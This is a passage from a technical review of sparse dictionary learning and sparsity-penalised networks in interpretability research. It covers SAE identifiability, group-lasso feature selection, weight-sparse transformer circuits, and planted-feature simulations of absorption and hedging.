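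The theorem also guarantees only that every feature has a latent, so most latents may not be features. This may matter in practice. On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with 66,000 latents from six random seeds, using a version with several frequency groups. Only 0.37% of the latents in one run had a close match in another, compared with 0.32% for TopK.

Nelson and colleagues study this agreement between runs without reference to the true features. They call an SAE identifiable if two training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and the same codes, apart from order and sign. If two runs disagree, at least one is wrong, but both can be wrong and still agree, because they can share an artifact of the penalty.

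Their impossibility theorem shows that two encoders can share a dictionary and still reconstruct the same activation equally well with entirely different latents. The construction has two pairs of columns that span the same plane, for example $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ alongside $(0.89,\,0.45)$ and $(0.45,\,0.89)$. The activation $(1,1)$ is the sum of the first pair and also about 0.75 times the sum of the second, so each encoder can use a different pair. The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist but doesn't show that trained SAEs resemble them.

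For their positive result, they relax restricted isometry to a condition that researchers can measure, requiring near-orthogonality only for columns active in either of two observed inputs, not for every subset. If two SAEs satisfy this condition, reconstruct nearly every input well, and have sufficiently varied codes, their dictionaries and codes must nearly agree, and the differences vanish as the reconstruction error goes to zero. While formalising the proof in the proof checker Lean with an AI model's help, they found that their original assumption about varied codes was too weak. The corrected version requires the codes for each set of active latents to spread over a region with positive volume, which excludes groups of latents whose strengths always keep the same proportions.

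### Errors from the encoder and from training

Training may end at a different dictionary even when the true one minimises the objective. Tang and colleagues divide the possible encoders into regions according to which latents each true feature activates. Within a region, their approximate loss is convex in the encoder and in the decoder separately, but not necessarily in both together, so spurious optima are possible.

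In their example, the features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both activate the same latent, whose decoder is $(0.5,\,0.5)$, while a second latent is dead. Each feature is reconstructed as $(0.5,\,0.5)$, for a total loss of 1, although two correct latents would bring the loss to zero. The gradient is zero, and changing only the encoder or only the decoder within the region does not help. No single latent can achieve a loss below 1 here, so reducing the loss requires reviving the dead one. That explains why restarting dead latents often improves SAEs. The failure comes from the optimisation, because the objective is lower at the correct solution.

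An encoder can also fail when the dictionary is good. It decides whether each latent is on using a single linear function of the activation, and *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* identifies a further gap whenever the correct on-off rule is not close to that form. Barin Pacela and colleagues illustrate the difference with a million features, 100 of them active. Ignoring constant factors, a solver that computes each code from scratch needs about 920 dimensions, while a purely linear readout needs about 20,000.

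Nelson and colleagues measured the encoder's share of the error by planting 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with positive and negative coefficients. They trained SAEs that keep the 40 largest activations by absolute value. The dictionaries of two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 after matching, but only 49% of the latents active on an input in either run were active in both. When a standard solver computed the codes from the same dictionaries, this overlap was 91%. An encoder that refines its code in five steps, combined with a penalty that encourages near-orthogonality, raised the overlap to 99.7% and cut the mean squared error from 0.318 to 0.001.

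On the language model Pythia-160M, adding the same five-step encoder again lowered the error from 0.179 to 0.148, but the overlap between runs fell from 53% to 38%. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the optimisation caused this drop. Another possibility is that real activations are not sparse sums of elements from one fixed dictionary, in which case a better fit would not necessarily increase the overlap between runs.

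In the simulations of Barin Pacela and colleagues, the main problem was the learned dictionary. SAEs did badly on new combinations of planted features, and replacing the encoder with a solver did not fix this when the solver used the SAE's dictionary. With the true dictionary, the same solver recovered the features almost perfectly. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between solving for codes and updating directions, did better than SAEs on small problems but also failed on large ones. The two sets of experiments are compatible because the encoder influences what the dictionary learns. A solver applied after training can correct the codes, but not the errors that poor codes caused in the directions during training. In the simulation by Nelson and colleagues, the five-step encoder also raised the agreement between dictionaries from 0.93 to 0.999.

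## Networks trained under a sparsity penalty

Applying a sparsity penalty while a network trains changes what the network computes, whereas an SAE's penalty leaves the network it describes unchanged. Statisticians use such training penalties to find which inputs an outcome depends on, and interpretability researchers use similar constraints to train networks that people can understand. Input selection is easier to judge, because an experimenter can generate data from a network that ignores certain inputs and check whether training with the penalty removes those inputs.

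### Selecting inputs with a network

Suppose the hospital expects blood pressure to depend on its 500 measurements in a nonlinear way and fits a neural network $f_\alpha$ with weights $\alpha$. The weights from measurement $k$ to the first hidden layer form one group, column $P_k$ of the first weight matrix, and the group lasso solves

$$\min_\alpha\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-f_\alpha(x_i)\big)^2+\lambda\sum_k\|P_k\|_2$$

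A true feature here is an input on which the function that generated the data depends.

Bach's theorems don't cover networks, because they assume that only one set of coefficients predicts best, and many weight settings of a network compute exactly the same function. *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (Dinh and Ho, 2020) starts with one hidden layer, the smooth activation function tanh and no redundant hidden units. Under these assumptions, the only ways to change the weights without changing the function are to swap hidden units or to flip the signs of the weights into and out of a unit. With 20 hidden units, there are still about $2.6\times10^{24}$ equivalent settings. But this number is finite, and swaps and flips never turn a zero column into a nonzero one, so the usual statistical arguments work near each setting.

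This argument fails when a network has redundant units. If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value, so those from an irrelevant input can be nonzero. Two units can also respond identically to an irrelevant input and cancel each other at the output. In both cases, the network can predict perfectly without depending on the input, even though the input's column is not zero. Nobody knows in advance how many units the true function needs, so a realistic theory has to allow for redundant ones.

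### A proof that tolerates equivalent networks

Later in 2020, Dinh and Ho's *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* gave the first proof of selection consistency for deep networks, including convolutional and many residual ones. The proof assumes that the data come from a network of the same architecture plus independent noise, though the architecture may be larger than necessary. The activation functions must be analytic, which includes tanh but excludes ReLU. The weights must stay within fixed bounds, and the network cannot grow with the sample. The inputs must have a positive, continuous density on an open region, which excludes categorical inputs such as blood group and any input that is an exact function of the others.

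Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of all weight settings that compute the true function. There is a $c_0>0$ such that, in every setting in $\mathcal H$, the column of each relevant input has length at least $c_0$, because otherwise $\mathcal H$ would contain a setting that ignores a relevant input. Zeroing the columns of the irrelevant inputs in any of these settings leaves the function unchanged and lowers the penalty. The penalty therefore pulls the estimate toward the settings whose irrelevant columns are zero, and the proof does not need to describe the rest of $\mathcal H$.

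The proof also has to show that a network with nearly optimal predictions has weights close to $\mathcal H$. The function $(x-y)^2$ illustrates the difficulty. Its minima fill the line $x=y$, so a value near zero doesn't place a point near any particular minimum, but it does place the point near the line. For analytic functions in general, Łojasiewicz's inequality guarantees this kind of closeness:

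$$R(\alpha)-R(\alpha^*)\ \ge\ c\,\operatorname{dist}(\alpha,\mathcal H)^{\nu}$$

Here $R$ is the expected squared error, $\alpha^*$ is the true setting, and $c$ and $\nu$ are positive constants. Dinh and Ho deduce that, with $\lambda_n$ proportional to $n^{-1/4}$, the group lasso shrinks the columns for irrelevant inputs toward zero at least as fast as $(\log n/n)^{1/(4(\nu-1))}$, while the columns for relevant inputs stay away from zero.

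These first estimates supply the weights for an adaptive group lasso, as in the linear case. Suppose the second stage still gave an irrelevant input a nonzero column $v$. Deleting $v$ would worsen the fit by at most a constant times $\|v\|$, and would reduce the penalty by $\zeta_n\|v\|/\|\hat v\|^\gamma$, where $\zeta_n$ is the second penalty's strength and $\hat v$ is the first estimate of that column. If $\zeta_n$ shrinks slowly enough, $\zeta_n/\|\hat v\|^\gamma$ grows without limit, so deleting $v$ eventually lowers the objective, and the best solution has no such column.

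Like Zou's result for linear models, the theorem needs no irrepresentable condition. However, it guarantees only that some $\nu$ exists, so its guarantee about convergence speed is weak. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound on the first estimate takes 16 times as much data if $\nu=2$ and about 65,000 times as much if $\nu=5$. The theorem also concerns the best solution of each objective, which gradient descent may not find.

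### Opposite errors in the simulation

Dinh and Ho tested the two methods on data from a known network with 50 inputs, 10 of them relevant, and three hidden layers of 20 units each. They drew the network's nonzero weights at random and used it to generate 100 data sets of 5,000 noisy observations each. They then trained networks on these data by proximal gradient descent, which applies the block soft-threshold after each gradient step. This set some columns to exactly zero, so they did not need to choose a cutoff afterwards. For both methods, they chose the penalty strength by prediction error on held-out data.

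The group lasso found the exact set of 10 relevant inputs in none of the 100 runs, and adding the adaptive second stage raised this to 63. In one run, both methods ended with a constant prediction that used no inputs. In the other 99, the group lasso kept every relevant input but failed to remove all the irrelevant ones. The adaptive method nearly always removed every irrelevant input, so almost all its failures came from dropping relevant ones.

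The choice of penalty strength may explain part of the group lasso's score. In linear regression, the strength that predicts best is too weak to exclude every irrelevant variable, and the same could be true here. The simulation therefore doesn't show that the group lasso would fail at every penalty strength. Dinh and Ho leave open whether the group lasso is inconsistent for networks.

Another experiment used the Boston housing data, which contain 506 house prices and 13 predictors. The group lasso kept all 13 predictors and the adaptive method kept 11, but nobody knows which predictors are truly relevant. The experiment was therefore repeated on 100 data sets, each with 13 added columns of random noise that were certainly irrelevant. The group lasso separated the noise from the original predictors poorly, and the adaptive method did much better. This test is easier than one with correlated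 variables. Independent noise meets the irrepresentable condition with $v_i=0$, so a method that removes it could still keep an irrelevant variable that correlates with several relevant ones.

### Later methods and time series

*LassoNet* (Lemhadri, Ruan and Tibshirani, 2019) addresses the same problem by giving every input a direct connection to the output and letting an input influence hidden units only if this connection is nonzero. A lasso penalty on the direct connections therefore controls which inputs the whole network can use. On the housing data with added noise, the model that predicted best used 11 original predictors and 2 noise columns.

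Theory has advanced since 2020, but not on the main open question, which is whether the plain group lasso is selection consistent. *Searching for Minimal Optimal Neural Networks* (2021) proves that an adaptive group lasso can find the correct number of hidden units in a network with one hidden layer, but still lists that question as open. *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a guarantee for finite samples, using Stein's method instead of a group penalty. The required sample size grows like $p^2$ for $p$ inputs, so Dinh and Ho's 50 inputs would require 2,500 times an unspecified constant. The theorem also requires an incoherence condition on the first layer's true weights, which an analyst can't observe.

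The most common application with many candidate inputs is neural Granger causality, which Tank and colleagues introduced in 2018. One time series Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the remaining series provide. The method trains a network to predict each series from the past of all of them, groups the first-layer weights by source series, and reports a link wherever a group is nonzero. This rule does not limit the share of false links. *Directed Brain–Body Graphs Across Timescales* (2026) reports that neural Granger causality found at least one link in 4 of 8 runs on a benchmark with no true links. Eight runs are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but they show that a nonzero group alone is poor evidence of a link.

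Removing small groups with a threshold can help, but the result then depends on the threshold. *A VAE-based Framework for Learning Multi-Level Neural Granger-Causal Connectivity* (2024) found that the accuracy of such prediction-based methods jumps once the threshold passes a certain level. According to *Mask2Cause* (2026), no neural Granger method is known to have a finite-sample guarantee for recovering the links. With 100 simulated linear series, the probability that its own method ranks a true link above a false one rose from 0.79 at 500 time points to 0.93 at 5,000. That score measures only the ranking, so a user would still need to choose a cutoff among the 10,000 candidate links.

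### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In input selection, a true feature is part of the process that generated the data. For researchers who want to understand a language model, a true feature is something the network represents and uses. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with the standard transformer architecture but with nearly all weights equal to zero, hoping that neurons with only a few connections would have simple roles.

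The method limits the number of nonzero weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the objective. After each training step, it keeps the largest entries of every weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The limit tightens gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero. A milder rule keeps a quarter of the activations. In a small comparison, this approach gave slightly lower loss than a smooth penalty on the number of nonzero weights. Most neurons remain, with few connections each, because the method removes individual weights rather than whole groups, as the group lasso does.

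The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks for them, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of nodes that can perform the task alone. A node is a neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes information, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A pruning algorithm learns which nodes to keep by minimising the task error plus a penalty for each node kept. It freezes the rest at their average activations over the training data.

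At the same task error, circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Gao and colleagues measured size in edges, which explains part of the gap. In a dense model, ten neurons that read from ten channels have 100 edges, while sparse training removes most such edges before pruning begins. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison on small story-writing models but counted nodes instead. Sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

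The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. When Gao and colleagues froze only the nodes in their circuits, performance on the tasks collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

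The bracket-counting circuit provides stronger evidence, because it led to predictions about the unpruned network. The circuit determines whether to close one list or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all preceding text and comparing the average with a threshold. If the unpruned network works the same way, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the network close only one bracket. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite error. Gao and colleagues observed both errors in the unpruned network.

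Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and spent about a day on each. On more complex tasks, some nodes still had several roles. The sparse models also require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. The team concludes that such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

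### Whether pruning finds the network's own circuit

Every nonzero weight in a sparse model is part of the model, so it cannot be an artifact in the way a spurious latent can. The pruned circuit, however, comes from a second optimisation, which searches an enormous number of node subsets for one with low task error. Drori's main concern is that this search can construct a mechanism that the full network doesn't use.

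One experiment used a pronoun task altered so that the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which makes no sense in the stories the model had learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. In another circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the text, although in the full network it focused on the name. Some nodes also changed roles, including one that was active on male names in the full network and on female names after pruning.

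In another experiment, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people, and Drori pruned it on sentences in which the two had different genders. A circuit can succeed on those sentences by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person's gender. The full model doesn't follow that rule, since it was right on 81% of sentences in which both people had the same gender. But many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target error produced circuits that failed almost completely on same-gender sentences, so a circuit can predict well during pruning while using the wrong rule.

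Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which gave him smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful. He concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but not necessarily the sparse training. Gao and colleagues had noted that their own circuits fail a stricter test, in which the supposedly irrelevant nodes take values from other inputs instead of staying frozen. A reply to Drori's post suggests a similar remedy, letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to disable so that a circuit can't rely on a convenient combination of deletions.

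Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing tasks. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where in ordinary text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect while applying to no more than half of the text. They tested each rule on one new sample of text and then, more strictly, on ten.

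| Model | Training | Nonzero weights that pass on one new sample | Pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Weight-sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori | Weight-sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori | Dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | Dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models have the same architecture and training text, so they offer the fairest comparison. Individual weights in dense models usually have tiny effects, which makes a rule harder to confirm, but the sparse models did better even among weights with effects of similar size. Still, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule. The rules are based only on nearby words, so some of these weights may have roles that the rules can't express. The rules also describe when a weight matters, but not what it computes.

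### From a sparse network to a dense one

A circuit found in a sparse network describes only that network, even if it is perfectly faithful. The models people use are dense and were trained without a sparsity penalty. A dense model could close strings correctly by spreading the work over hundreds of neurons, or by a different method. In that case, using the sparse model's circuit to explain the dense model would attribute to the dense model a structure that comes from the sparsity penalty.

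In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) show that two networks can compute nearly the same function with very different neurons. They trained a small story model in which only 8 of 8,192 neurons per layer are active at a time, and then trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of its layers. The dense layer's error was about 8% of the output's variance. Each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons. For example, one dense neuron combined sparse neurons for words that follow "own", "they", "together" and "upon". A dense network trained on text instead of on imitating a sparse layer might also differ in function.

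Some evidence suggests that sparse and dense models behave alike. Gao and colleagues found that the same tokens tend to be hard for both, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different random starts. Dense models of similar ability also failed on the long nested lists. These results are compatible with a shared mechanism but don't establish one, because different mechanisms can fail on the same inputs.

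To link sparse and dense models more directly, they trained a sparse model together with *bridges* to an existing dense model. Before every attention and neuron layer, a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training rewards accurate translation, as well as good predictions when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other. They then altered the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a second task, where the model had to choose between a colon and a new line.

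These edits show that the dense model has a direction that affects its choice of quotation mark, but not that it computes this direction with the sparse model's circuit, because a bridge matches activations between layers, not the weights within them. Gao and colleagues also point out that each bridge works like an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so it could inherit the problems of learned dictionaries. They suggest building bridged models for narrow behaviours, such as deception or refusal, and using them as evidence in a safety case. That use would require testing every claimed step in the dense model.

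### Factorising a dense network's own weights

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense model instead. They approximate each of its weight matrices $W$ by a product of two sparse ones, using a sample of the activations $h$ that enter it:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb E\,\|hW-hAB\|_2^2\quad\text{with at most }K\text{ nonzero entries in }A\text{ and }B$$

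Each intermediate unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and researchers can score and remove it like a neuron. A few thousand tokens of text were enough to closely replace a single matrix of GPT-2 small, while methods that train a new component needed about a million. The resulting circuits also had fewer edges at equal accuracy, and this held when Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix in the far larger Qwen3.5-27B.

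Replacing all 48 attention and neuron matrices of GPT-2 small was harder, because the errors accumulate. The loss in predicting text fell from 3.90 to 3.44 after the researchers fine-tuned the nonzero values. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 but needed 2.9 billion tokens, against 21 million for the decomposition. Circuits from the two models were of similar quality on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the sparse-trained model's circuits hardly reduced its performance. However, this sparse training was mild. About a third of the weights were nonzero, compared with one in 1,000 in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, and the activations were not sparse.

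The fine-tuning also weakens the link to the original model. It minimised the error in predicting text, not the difference from GPT-2, so the replacement may have moved toward a different computation. Without fine-tuning, the replacement is closer to GPT-2, but many other pairs of factors have the same product, as in dictionary learning, so the choice of units still depends on the sparsity limit. As a control, Yan and colleagues tried exact factorisations with dense factors, which produced circuits with more edges. This confirms that sparse factors give smaller circuits, but it doesn't show whether their units are the ones that GPT-2 uses.

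Yan and colleagues found some evidence that the original dense model uses the input direction of one unit. They used that direction to edit the dense weights, which raised the model's preference for "down" over "left" after the prompt "The opposite of up is". The edit disturbed seven unrelated prompts less than edits based on random units did. An edit built directly from the dense model's activation on the original prompt did better still.

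Dense networks may also be easier to interpret than this work assumes. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a computation in a dense language model can be described as sparsely with ordinary neurons as with SAE latents, and they trace circuits through those neurons directly. This method needs no bridge or replacement model, but the circuits it finds still need the checks that Drori applied to pruning.

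## Simulations with planted, correlated features

To test whether an SAE recovers true features, an experimenter can choose the features in advance. The experimenter picks some directions, decides how often each is active and which ones tend to occur together, and adds up the active directions to produce artificial activations. After training an SAE on these activations, the experimenter can check whether it found the chosen directions. Most such simulations plant single directions with positive strengths. David Chanin is an author of nearly all the studies discussed here, so they are less independent than the same number of studies by unrelated researchers would be, but the smallest involve only two features and are easy to check by hand.

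### Splitting and absorption

*Splitting* spreads one true feature over several latents. Suppose the true features are "red" and "triangle", which have perpendicular directions of length 1 and occur independently, and the SAE has three latents. If each feature has its own latent, a red triangle incurs an L1 penalty of $1+1=2$. If the third latent points along the sum of the two directions, it can represent a red triangle by itself with a penalty of 1.41, the length of the sum. "Red" then activates one latent on red circles and a different one on red triangles. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) credit this example to a 2024 post by Demian Till.

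Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B and found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". A classifier that used both latents recognised the letter clearly better than one limited to a single latent, so the feature was easy to recover by combining the two.

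*Absorption* is harder to notice. The L1 penalty that merged "dog" into the "labrador" latent also favors every partial step in that direction. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", again perpendicular and of length 1. The word "short" always starts with S, so the SAE only ever meets $f_1$ alone or $f_1+f_2$. Suppose the second latent's direction includes a share $\delta$ of $f_1$, and the first latent's encoder subtracts the same share whenever $f_2$ is present. The SAE then reconstructs both inputs perfectly for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1. If decoder directions must have length 1, the penalty on "short" is

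$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta=0$ to 1.41 at $\delta=1$. At that point the "starts with S" latent is silent on "short", and the other latent carries both features. The proof in *A is for Absorption* gives a lower penalty, $2-\delta$, because it lets the absorbing direction grow longer at no cost, but absorption still pays without that advantage. The reconstruction is equally good either way, so even a weak penalty decides the matter.

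Chanin and colleagues simulated four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four latents on them. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made one feature, active on 5% of inputs, occur only with a more general feature, active on 25%. With a penalty coefficient of just 0.00003, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one's latent, while the two unrelated features stayed intact.

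A TopK rule has no penalty, but it can also favor absorption. If only one latent can be active, the true dictionary has a squared error of 1 on "short" and the absorbing dictionary has an error of 0. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in TopK SAEs trained on the language model Llama 3.2 1B.

Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature varied in strength, the absorbing latent supplied a fixed amount of it, about 0.78, and the general latent supplied the rest. At a strength of 1, the general latent had an activation of 0.22 instead of 1, and at 0.75 it was inactive. An analyst who checked only whether the general latent was active would miss the drop from 1 to 0.22.

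The name "absorption" comes from a latent in a Gemma 2 SAE that was active on most tokens starting with S but inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar as the first latent's to the "starts with S" direction found by a supervised classifier, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off had a large effect on the model's choice of first letter, but removing the "starts with S" component from the latent eliminated this effect. So the model was using the general feature on this word even though the feature's own latent was off. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, since it only includes cases where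 the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates.

### Hedging with too few latents

*Hedging* occurs when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features. *Feature Hedging* starts with the smallest case, two perpendicular features and one latent. Feature $f_1$ is active on 25% of inputs, and the experiments vary how often $f_2$ is active alongside it.

| Relation | $f_2$ active when $f_1$ is on | $f_2$ active when $f_1$ is off | What the latent learns | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
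|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | $f_1$ only | Not needed |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$ | No |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$ | Yes |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | $f_1$ minus some $f_2$ | No |

The signs follow from the decoder's learned offset, which supplies the average amount of $f_2$ on every input. Adding some of $f_2$ to the latent reduces the error if $f_2$ is more common than average when the latent is active, and subtracting some reduces it if $f_2$ is less common. In the independent case the offset needs no correction, and it contains 0.2 of $f_2$, exactly the feature's frequency.

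The loss curve for a single latent shows why the mixture has lower loss. Suppose $f_1$ occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with $f_2$ on 10%, and there is no offset. A latent that points exactly along $f_1$ has no error on the first kind of input and a squared error of 1 on the second, for an average of 0.100 over all inputs. Turning it 17 degrees toward $f_2$ raises the first error to 0.08 but cuts the second to 0.45, which lowers the average to 0.070, the minimum for any direction. Because squared error penalizes large misses disproportionately, the small error added on the more common inputs is outweighed by the reduction on the rarer ones.

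That calculation has no sparsity penalty, so reconstruction error alone is enough to cause hedging. Adding an L1 penalty with coefficient 0.1 barely moves the minimum, because the mixed latent is active on the same inputs and its average activation is almost unchanged. A strong penalty prevented hedging only in the positive-correlation case, where $f_2$ sometimes occurs without $f_1$. In that case, a mixed latent also activates on $f_2$ alone, and those extra activations increase the penalty.

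With a second latent, the SAE recovered both features exactly, whether their correlation was positive or negative. Correlation alone therefore does not prevent recovery when the dictionary is wide enough. Dorrell reached a similar conclusion by training two-element dictionaries on planted pairs. Substantial mixing appeared only where his optimality condition predicted it, and even a strongly correlated pair can avoid mixing if each feature sometimes reaches its extremes without the other. A hierarchical pair does not meet this requirement, and with two latents the result is absorption.

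Widening an SAE reduces hedging but allows more absorption. Hedging mixes another feature into both a latent's encoder and its decoder, whereas absorption leaves the general latent's decoder direction correct and subtracts the specific feature only in its encoder. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso used this difference to look for hedging in real SAEs. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, compared with an SAE trained equally long without additions. The movement was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and was still above their baseline at 65,536. The baseline used random directions, which is lenient because any two SAEs trained on the same activations may differ mostly along directions that matter in those activations. In one example that does look like hedging, adding a latent for style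 sheets in web pages removed that latent's direction mainly from an old latent for the attribute that links to style sheets and other files.

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced to reduce absorption, show the trade-off between absorption and hedging in a single design. They require the first few latents to reconstruct the input alone, then a larger set that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. A general latent in the smallest set can't stop firing on "short", because that set has no specific latent to replace it. But the smallest set acts like a very narrow SAE, so it hedges. In a simulation with one general and three specific features, weighting the inner reconstruction at 0.25 made the two errors nearly cancel. When the specific features had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all three.

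### An L0 that is too low

An SAE can have enough latents in total but be allowed to activate too few at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso isolated this problem with five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature was correlated with the other four. They used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs and so fixes only the average number per input. With L0 set to 2, the SAE learned the features exactly. They then started an SAE from the correct solution and set L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature, positive or negative depending on the sign of the correlation. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

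Negative mixing could be widespread in language models because most topics exclude each other. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Steering a model with that latent would also push it away from Harry Potter, in a direction that may not correspond to anything the model has represented.

The single-latent curve also explains a result from the larger simulation, which had 50 planted features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. An SAE limited to 5 active latents reconstructed the input better than the true dictionary did under the same limit. The true dictionary omits the features excluded by the limit entirely. A mixed latent adds part of the features that usually occur with its main feature, and they are present often enough that this lowers the average error. At L0 values of 1 and 2, the trained SAEs still reconstructed better than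 the true dictionary, although their latents bore little resemblance to the planted features.

Setting L0 to 18 also produced mixed latents, but many latents were still correct, whereas at 5 every one was affected. The errors at low L0 were harder to undo. An SAE that began training at an L0 of 20 and moved gradually to 11 ended with the correct features, but one that began at 2 and moved up to 11 kept many wrong ones. Tang and colleagues, whose example showed how a shared latent can trap training, also proved that such traps are common in their model of very sparse features. A trap exists for every way an encoder can divide the features among latents so that at least one latent responds to several features.

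According to a theorem in *Sparse but Wrong*, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error when some inputs have more than $K$ active features. Tilting an active latent slightly toward a feature that the limit of $K$ excludes lowers the error. The theorem requires only that features occur together, and it predicts a positive tilt for every such pair. The simulations, however, showed no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing at negative correlation. The mismatch is probably due to offsets, which the SAE in the theorem lacks. A trained SAE can use its offset to supply the average of an excluded feature, so tilting a latent helps only when the features are correlated.

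### Detecting the right L0 from the decoder

Nobody can read the true L0 off a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. If two latents contain shares $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of the same third feature, and all the features are perpendicular, the cosine similarity of their directions is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$ instead of zero. They average its absolute value over all pairs of the $h$ latents:

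$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i,d_j)\right|$$

The proposal is to train SAEs at many values of L0 and look for the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$. In the simulation with 50 features, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11. It stayed near 11 when the researchers represented the features in only 40 dimensions, so that they overlapped. The result also held for JumpReLU, in which each latent outputs zero below its own learned threshold. There, a wide range of penalty strengths led to an L0 close to 11 without any search.

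For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below roughly 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents, tested on more than 100 tasks, performed best at about the same L0. Most of the public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed have an L0 below 100, so many of them may contain mixed latents throughout.

The minimum is not always sharp. In one layer of Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and the two researchers recommend the measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to activate too often and others too rarely, so a single L0 may not suit the whole dictionary.

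A low $c_{\text{dec}}$ also doesn't prove that the directions are right. If the true features are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the wrong dictionary $(0.71,\,0.71)$ and $(0.71,\,-0.71)$ also has a similarity of zero. With absorption, $c_{\text{dec}}$ can be high even when L0 is correct, because the "starts with S" latent and the latent that absorbed it have a similarity of 0.71 whether or not L0 is correct. The simulations that validated the measure had correlations but no hierarchy, so they don't show where the minimum would be if absorption were common.

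### The geometry built into the encoder

The choice of encoder also limits which features a latent can match, whatever the width and L0. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) analyses the region of activation space in which a latent is on. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is on wherever a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold, so its region is one side of a flat boundary. It can match a feature exactly only if a flat boundary separates the inputs that contain the feature from all the others.

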